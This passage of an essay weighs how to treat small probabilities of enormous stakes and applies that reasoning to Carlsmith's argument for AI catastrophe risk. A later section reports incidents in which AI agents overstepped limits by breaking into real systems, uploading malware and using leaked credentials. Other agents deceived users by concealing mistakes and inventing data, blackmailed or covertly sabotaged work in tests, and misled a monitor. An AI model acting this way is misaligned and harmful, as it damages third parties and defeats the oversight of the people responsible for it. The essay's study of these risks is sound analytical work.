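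Strong evidence can overcome the penalty if the number of people at stake is not too large. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. Yudkowsky guesses that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 100 billion humans have lived so far. The prior chance of being among so few people on whom so much depends is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that penalty takes 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Looking around a room on Earth is therefore enough, provided that almost nobody else in the universe has experiences like ours. When 8 billion lives are at stake, the penalty is only about 33 bits, and a president with nuclear launch codes has good evidence of being in that position.

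Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) would require on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than a brain can take in. Yudkowsky imagines a man who sticks to such a prior. Even when the mugger tears a hole in the sky, the man won't believe that paying would save anyone. A colleague then explains dark energy with simple equations that fit all the telescope data, but the man rejects those too, because they would allow our descendants to create a googolplex people.

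Suppose instead that the man updates on the evidence, and that a burning hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. He multiplies his prior of 1/N by a billion, then by N lives, and gets a billion expected lives whatever N is. He therefore pays, though he still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring the hole but suspiciously clever. He says he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, since people with good priors almost never see strong evidence for something they had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He concedes that this isn't strictly coherent, and calls the problem "wide-open".

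Without Hanson's reason, a penalty on large promises can look like an excuse. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, by the philosophers Hiller and Hasan (2023), Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at less than 1 in x million. The mugger replies that whenever he offers x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently offer the same, which makes Pascal's expected gain infinite. Pascal protects himself again by putting 2ˣ into his formula, but his only reason for the change is that he wants to keep his wallet.

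Counting people gives an independent reason to doubt promises of enormous value, at least where that value consists of people and their experiences. The argument applies even to Bostrom's mugger, who promises 10¹⁸ happy days to one man, because only a few of those days can contain a decision that settles all the rest. It doesn't obviously apply to a promise of something vast and beautiful that nobody would see.

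*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that after Beckstead and Thomas's results, the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet is to build such a penalty into one's prior. The post concedes that someone who does this may still take some long-shot gambles. It also concedes that evidence may overturn the penalty, though that seems more like a strength in a rule about belief.

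### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked instead at how well grounded an estimate is. His example in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. If we treat the restaurants in this way, their scores are:

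- New restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97
- Older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 ≈ 4.70

Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. Experience gives us a prior for how much good actions do, which he takes to be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the less certain of the two gets less weight. With Karnofsky's prior it comes to

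adjusted value = X ÷ (1 + s²)

| Estimate (X) | Error (s) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky assumes that a mugger's claim is so rough that the error in its estimated value, X, is as large as X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X, so a bigger promise is worth less. He contrasts this with the common argument that a huge claim deserves attention even if it is 99.99% likely to be wrong. For an estimate of a million, a 99.99% discount leaves a value of 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about a millionth.

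Such an adjustment also protects against the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than estimated. As Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a hundred charities all achieve nothing, and a donor's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking charity will seem to be worth about 2.5 on average, because choosing the highest estimate means choosing one with a large error in its favour.

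Someone who multiplies their credence in each prediction of doom by its stakes and picks the largest result is exposed to the same bias, even if they settle on AI. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) also finds the conditions for this bias in informal comparisons between charities, where nobody writes down a number. It discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution, though Karnofsky did not mention the optimizer's curse directly. Shrinking each estimate toward the prior, by more when its error is larger, removes the bias if the prior is right.

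It is hard to get the prior right, and its tails matter most. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that an action is worth more than 100 is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Yet the development of the smallpox vaccine surely did more than a hundred times as much good as most things people do. A fat-tailed prior, under which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible, can give very different results. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing. This prior also has a standard deviation of about 1. Now someone estimates that an action is worth 100, with an error of 20:

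- Normal prior: adjusted value 0.25
- Fat-tailed prior: adjusted value 96

The estimate is good enough to show that this is very probably one of the rare valuable actions, but someone with the normal prior can hardly learn this from it. If the error is 100 instead of 20, the fat-tailed prior also leaves less than 0.02, so very rough estimates are still worth little. But fat tails can make the mugger's argument work again. If the prior chance that an action is worth N falls more slowly than 1/N as N grows, a larger promise again has a larger expected value, however rough the evidence. Karnofsky's formula assumes that the chance falls at least that fast, and Hanson's argument gives a reason to think it does.

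Toby Ord, a philosopher who had helped found a rival group of charity advisers, objected in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is correct for the mugger's case, but he didn't explain why there. He added that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries isn't log-normal, because some programmes do harm and others pay for themselves.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the width of the prior. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved, for charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, described the top 5% of them, and calculated the typical cost. It is about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by up to a factor of 10.

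Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and that he couldn't usefully state the right prior for charities. His adjustment explains why a wild guess deserves little weight, but the woman can't use it to tell whether a claim about AI or about hell is a wild guess.

### Has anyone tested the model?

The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, commenting on Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argued that even an arbitrarily small probability can be credible if it is well supported. Voting seems about as worthwhile with a trillion people as with a million, because the benefit grows as the chance of deciding the election shrinks. If well-tested models showed that a new asteroid-tracking programme had a 1 in a trillion chance of averting extinction, Chappell would take that number at face value. He would reserve "Pascalian" for tiny probabilities that someone has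 more or less made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

He trusts robust probabilities, which are anchored in data or a tested model, so that further inquiry is unlikely to move them by orders of magnitude. Aviation has many of them, because airliners have flown enormous distances and engineers have studied the crashes. Another commenter pointed out that we can't learn to prevent a catastrophe for humanity this way, because we can't go through it thousands of times.

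A third commenter described estimating whether a year of his own work on AI safety would prevent a catastrophe. He had to multiply five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are ten times too high, the answer is 100,000 times too high. If the errors are independent, the answer is still typically off by a factor of more than 100.

Arguing about a probability often shows whether it is robust. One commenter recalled school debates in which someone claims that a disaster is 1% likely. An opponent takes a minute to argue this down to 0.1% and another to argue it down to 0.01%, then says she has five more equally good arguments but no time to give them. The first speaker replies that 0.01% of an enormous disaster is still enormous. But if he can foresee that more discussion would lower his credence, he should lower it now.

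Robustness is a flawed pass-or-fail test because a shaky probability isn't necessarily too high. Suppose the woman thinks the true risk from AI is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001%. Her probability isn't robust, since these estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but her credence should still be their average, about 5%. When two equally likely estimates are this far apart, the higher one largely determines the average, and she can't use the lower one instead merely because she is unsure.

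Replying to Chappell, Lewis agreed that poor grounding matters but preferred to account for it with a number, such as a sceptical prior. He wrote that someone who finds the whole idea of AI risk outlandish might reasonably cut the estimates by orders of magnitude, but should then take the resulting figure at face value. This seems the better approach because it discounts a badly supported 1% estimate without treating it as zero.

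### Running the argument backwards

In another comment on Lewis's post, a forum user, apparently sanjay, proposed a "Reversal/Inconsistency Test", under which we should ignore the reasoning for an action if it supports an incompatible action equally well. The mugger promises Pascal an immense reward for paying, but there might equally be an unseen anti-mugger who will give him an even bigger reward for refusing. Pascal has no reason to favour the mugger, even though he is the one standing in the alley.

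The test applies to actions, so a response to a probable catastrophe can fail it. In one of sanjay's examples, Cassie makes a hundred precise, varied and correct predictions, then predicts that her country will probably explode. If everyone stamps their left foot at once, this is equally likely to save the country or destroy it immediately. Stamping fails the test even though the danger is real, but asking Cassie for more information does not.

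Sanjay also applied the test to AI as he thought some people viewed it in 2022. If human-level AI had only a 10⁻¹² chance of arriving within 200 years, safety research done now might do as much harm as good, for instance by speeding up the technology. He objected that nobody would know how to help, which he thought mattered more than the low probability.

Hiller and Hasan give the test a more careful defence, modelled on the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. They argue that the mugger tricks Pascal by making one remote possibility vivid and leaving its mirror images out of the calculation. For every unlikely reward Pascal might get by paying, he is equally likely to get one of the same size by keeping his wallet. He can then ignore both without ignoring small probabilities in general. A needless drive, for example, has a slight chance of making the climate worse and an even slighter chance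 of making it better. These chances don't cancel, so Hiller and Hasan think drivers should count the difference.

Yudkowsky's objection that such possibilities won't cancel exactly still applies, because hearing the mugger say "save" must favour one of them at least a little. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words may count against him, since someone with unlimited powers would have little need for a stranger's money. But a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* noted that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

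It isn't clear which of these considerations is stronger, and with 10⁴⁰ lives at stake, we would need to know. A difference in probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰ would then change the expected number of deaths by one, and nobody can judge symmetry that precisely. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the same difference is negligible. The reversal test is therefore most reliable for stakes of ordinary size, while enormous stakes need a prior probability that shrinks as the stakes grow, like Hanson's.

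People also misuse the test by showing only that an opposite story exists. The programmer Bram Cohen dismisses predictions of AI doom as speculation and says that opposite predictions, such as AI bringing utopia, are "just as plausible". If they were, that would partly support his conclusion, but he doesn't compare the evidence for the two outcomes.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Chappell's 1 in a trillion has a further problem, which is that even a well-tested model is more likely than that to contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

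P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is just 1 in 1,000. The formula gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

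The probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

If anything, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts make such errors even when a lot depends on the answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

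The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in the United States, provides a closer parallel. Before it opened, physicists calculated that the chance that it would produce a particle that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, though the new argument could also have flaws.

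A small probability is more credible when several independent arguments support it, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear any black holes it might create. They should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the harmlessness of natural cosmic-ray collisions would then be evidence that they were safe too. If they were both stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that still exist. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in a million.

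The same arithmetic counts against anyone who dismisses AI risk on the strength of one argument. Suppose someone argues that machines could never threaten humanity, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion if his argument is sound. If he allows a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, his estimate of the risk should be about one in a thousand. To get below one in a million, he would have to be 99.99% sure of his argument.

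An atheist has the same difficulty. If she is 99% sure of her argument that there is no hell, and would put the chance of hell at 1 in 1,000 without it, her credence should be at least 1 in 100,000, which is too high to dismiss if she ignores only probabilities below one in a million. The correction also lowers extreme confidence in doom. Someone may have an argument that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.9%. If he thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and would put the risk at 5% without it, his estimate should be about 90%. A moderate estimate barely changes when the chance of a flaw is small, so the formula doesn't particularly support a figure like 1%.

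If a possible mistake can raise the probability of anything, we may seem to have reason to fear everything. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Their answer amounts to the reversal test. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous.

*Pascal's Muggle* gives another answer. Yudkowsky admits that he could not make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. But his fallibility can't raise the probability of every claim he rejects, because the probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 1. For example, ten thousand incompatible stories can't each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the woman's whole picture of the world is wrong, it could be wrong in countless ways, and the stranger's story is only one of them. She can therefore defend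 a credence like 10⁻²⁰ without claiming to be infallible.

So the estimate depends mainly on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the reassuring argument fails, which is the number people know least about. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it bold to assume this without further argument, but they also have no data showing that the chance is higher.

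They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the figure to about 10⁻⁷. Karnofsky objected to this passage in the comments on GiveWell's post because it uses the kind of flat percentage discount he rejects. His objection is good against a mugger, who can always name a number large enough to overcome a flat discount, but weaker for a collider, because nobody can raise the stakes to suit the argument.

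### Questions for any high-stakes claim

These proposals suggest five questions for deciding how seriously to take a claim. The table applies them to a large asteroid impact and to the stranger's promise.

| Question | Asteroid impact | Stranger's promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism:** by what steps would it happen? | Ordinary physics | Magic, with no steps given |
| **Precedent:** has anything like it happened before? | Yes, including the impact that helped to kill off the dinosaurs | No known case |
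| **Evidence that could have come out otherwise:** what might have counted against the claim? | Searches of the sky, which could have found nothing near Earth's path | Nothing he has offered, since he would say the same if he were lying |
| **Asymmetry:** does the proposed action help more than its opposite? | Yes, because early warning makes deflection easier | No clear reason to think so |
| **Robustness:** how far could more research move the probability? | Perhaps tenfold | By any number of orders of magnitude |

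The question about evidence is the easiest to overlook, because a claim that predicts nothing is consistent with everything we observe. Cassie's warning deserves attention because any of her hundred predictions could have failed. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for rare disasters. If the model behind an estimate also predicts how often smaller disasters of the same kind happen, we can compare that prediction with the historical record.

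The answers should raise or lower a credence by degrees, and a claim can do badly on one question without being absurd. New technologies, for example, usually lack a precedent. Nobody had set off an atomic bomb when Bethe and Konopinski did their calculation, but the proposed mechanism was definite enough for them to work out what would happen.

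## What evidence for AI catastrophe exists apart from opinion?

Nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way Bethe and Konopinski calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and there is no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from. The case for catastrophic AI risk therefore rests on a proposed mechanism and on observations that might have counted against it.

### A mechanism in six premises

The best-known account of the mechanism is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argues that a capable system that plans ahead will often have reason to gain power, because power helps with most goals. If its goal is not quite what its makers intended, it also has reason to resist correction. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, such a system would work against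 the people who tried to contain it.

Carlsmith's argument covers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the ones before it are true. The two right-hand columns below show how the total changes if one premise's probability changes and the other five keep his values.

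| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Total if this premise is certain | Total if it is only 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| **Alignment:** safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
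| **Damage:** some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| **Catastrophe:** that outcome destroys most of the future's value | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

His own total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

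These numbers are still one man's opinion, and he called them unstable. The total was about 1% with low inputs and about 40% with high inputs, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The probability is not robust, but a factor of 40 is small compared with the uncertainty about the stranger's promise.

It is also hard to make the total tiny. Someone who doubts only the disempowerment premise would have to put it below 0.08% to bring the total under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and below about 1 in 128,000 to bring it under 1 in a million. She could instead reach exactly 1 in a million by giving all six premises 10% each, but she would have to stay that doubtful about each premise even assuming all the earlier ones were true.

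Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can bias the result. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. Carlsmith tried three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to his numbers by then. He added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, and left out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

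### Uncertainty about the inputs

Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that this kind of multiplication makes the danger look larger than it probably is. He asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk to give a probability for each step of a version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, but Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

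A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and we think the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the four equally likely combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the risk is 9% or less in three cases out of four. One low number is enough to make the product low, and with six steps there are more chances of a low number.

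The average of those four results is still 25%, however, and when a probability is uncertain, the average is the credence to act on. The same applies to Bates's survey. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the average risk across all the combinations is the 18.7% he started with. So his result shows that a typical world is safer than the average suggests, but it doesn't change how much risk a person should think she faces.

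Bates recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and thinks the best early clue is whether alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) turns out to be easy. He says his result depends on every step being necessary for catastrophe. If there were several separate routes to catastrophe, a high probability for any one of them would make the overall risk high, and uncertainty would push the typical result up instead of down. He doesn't consider 1.6% negligible, and says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him.

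### What AI agents have done

In 2021 almost nothing in Carlsmith's argument could be observed directly. By late 2026 some of it could, because companies were running AI agents that worked for hours without supervision.

Capability and incentives look much less doubtful than they did. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data from the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI itself helped, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't easily check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).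 The assessment adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

As for incentives, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list, which includes $500 billion in computing deals and the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If we treat both premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other four numbers, his estimate comes to about 10%. Treating them as certain goes a little too far, since he required systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, but the calculation shows that the argument now depends mostly on the remaining premises.

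The alignment premise has received the most new evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was taking a test that required it to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computer. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left it connected to the internet.

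In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic at first took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then tested this explanation by restarting the model from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. If the model had simply been mistaken, clearer signs of a real network should have stopped it. They mostly didn't, even when they made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a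 model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

The faulty set-up can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions.

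IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six similar cases that OpenAI has published. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions in their own working notes to conceal mistakes from the user. Another model, asked about earnings in a Californian county, found someone's exposed access key and used it without permission. When that didn't produce the figures, it made them up and presented them as real.

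None of this shows how common such behaviour is. OpenAI cautioned that its cases were not evidence of frequency (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad as its four incidents, but it looked closely at only the 9.2 million that showed enough signs of internet access.

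The evidence shows that a developer can build a useful system and miss a serious flaw in it. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause afterwards. That supports part of the alignment premise. It is less clear whether safe systems are *much* harder to build, because the newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

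An older test shows an even larger improvement. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive at a fictional company in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026), but Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results. The article also describes newer simulations in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, and did so covertly in 11 of them.

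Evidence for the damage premise is thinner. Carlsmith's mechanism does appear on a small scale. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, seeking money as a means to an unrelated end. In a controlled experiment described by ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, Mythos 5 shut down another agent that was competing with it.

But Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that agents had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, tried to escape oversight, or worked together. OpenAI's best-known incident is more worrying on coordination. In July the company disclosed that agents in training had bypassed internal controls and acted together in a breach involving the software platform Hugging Face. The harm in all these cases was still a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars, an amount Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane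 Katrinas.

### From misbehaviour to loss of control

No observation so far tests the disempowerment premise directly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes from which humanity can recover, even if they affect a tenth of the world's population, and existential ones, from which it can't. The incidents of 2026 were neither kind of catastrophe. They are evidence that AI systems sometimes do harmful things their developers didn't want, but much more would have to go wrong before humanity permanently lost control.

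Carlsmith thought people might well stop the process partway. He expected increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries like the United States, and countries have refrained from cloning humans. The response to the 2026 incidents has followed this pattern on a small scale. Anthropic added monitors that can block an agent while it works, and found that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

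He also described ways correction could fail, and there is now some evidence on these. One is that capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from smaller failures, especially once AI does much of the work of improving AI. METR's finding about Anthropic makes this more plausible. Another is that safety measures cost money or reduce performance, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage.

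A misaligned system might also behave well until it could misbehave without being caught. It would need to know when it was being watched, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, lists this awareness as a separate condition. Nobody has caught a model waiting like this on a large scale, but a model can mislead a monitor without any such plan. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's stated reasons led the monitor to classify the attack as only a simulation.

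The best overall assessment of present danger comes from METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capability rather than the reliability of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could veto its publication but removed nothing.

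This criticism matters for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) because the report's low risk rating depends heavily on the judgment that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, the company considers a catastrophe only "somewhat likely" to be averted. As with the report on a one-in-a-billion disaster discussed earlier, much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reassuring argument is wrong.

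A model that is safe because it is weak will not stay safe as it improves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A low risk in 2026 is only weak evidence about the risk by 2070, Carlsmith's deadline.

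### Which past events are comparable?

With the decisive premise untested, people fall back on comparisons, and the choice of comparison does much to determine the answer.

Sceptics have mostly made their case in the popular press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that argued rigorously against the idea that AI poses an existential risk. The most substantial attempt came a few months later in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming its rivals. They object that utopians and pessimists both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

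In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales. They expect people and advanced AI to divide labour between them, and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They recommend making society resilient to many kinds of failure, and think that treating AI as humanlike leads to the wrong precautions.

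If this is right, the probability of the disempowerment premise should be far below 40%, because people would have decades to notice and fix problems. Parts of the 2026 record fit this view. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which makes them sound like industrial accidents that ordinary safety measures could prevent.

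But the comparison with electricity works better for AI as a tool than for agents that look for another route when blocked, as one did by opening an email account. Slow adoption across the economy is also less reassuring if AI companies are the fastest adopters, because they use AI to improve AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that control over the world takes much longer to acquire than skill at research, and none of the incidents shows otherwise.

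The comparison with a separate species also has problems. The usual argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so we should be wary of building something more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems.

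A third comparison is with earlier predictions of doom. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Carlsmith mentions a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker that collects dire, false predictions about nuclear weapons. Carlsmith also says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have the bomb by 2021 than did.

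This record is a good reason to lower an estimate, but only to a limited extent. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). After a hundred false alarms, the next would have about a 1% chance of being right, and it would take about a million false alarms to lower that chance to 1 in a million. The rule assumes that we started with no idea how often such predictions come true, so its estimate is probably too high. But our record would contain no human extinctions however high the risk had been, because nobody would have survived to record one. Ehrlich's mistake is better evidence, because people would have been alive to notice if he had been right.

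It also matters which predictions we count, since a prophecy based on a dream isn't comparable to a warning based on a mechanism that people have partly observed. Some warnings turn out wrong because people act on them. None of these comparisons fits AI well enough to produce a probability by itself. Together, they seem a reason to be less confident of catastrophe than the people most worried about AI, but they don't give much support to a probability low enough to ignore.

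### What would lower the estimate?

From Carlsmith's premises, we can say in advance what evidence would suggest a lower risk. His premise about capability would become doubtful again if AI progress stalled, and so would his premise about incentives if companies found that specialised tools that don't make their own plans worked as well as agents.

For alignment, the most useful observation would be a rate of harmful behaviour that kept falling as models became more capable. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replication is a start, but in every case the later models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do in the real world. The evidence would be more convincing if tests before release correctly predicted which problems would appear afterwards, or if a fault did not return in the next generation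 of models once researchers had found and removed its cause.

We could test the disempowerment premise by looking at how well people contain serious failures. Quick detection would be encouraging, but the record so far is poor. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of its new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. If developers began to catch such cases within hours, and safety rules held even when they were expensive, it would be reasonable to give this premise a much lower probability. If we treated capability and incentives as certain and put the alignment and disempowerment premises at 10% each, Carlsmith's total would be about 0.6%.

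The absence of a catastrophe should count for little while AI models are too weak to take control. Such models will fail to do so whether or not they are well aligned, so people who worry about catastrophe and people who don't both expect another year without one. The absence would be much better evidence of safety if models were capable of taking control and had plenty of chances to try.

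## What probabilities do AI researchers and forecasters give?

No experiment can yet measure how likely the premises that remain in doubt are, so several groups have asked people for estimates. In the best-known survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Superforecasters, people with outstanding accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have given a figure more than ten times lower, and people who lead work on AI safety have given one five times higher. Part of this gap reflects real disagreement, but the groups were also answering different questions.

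### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

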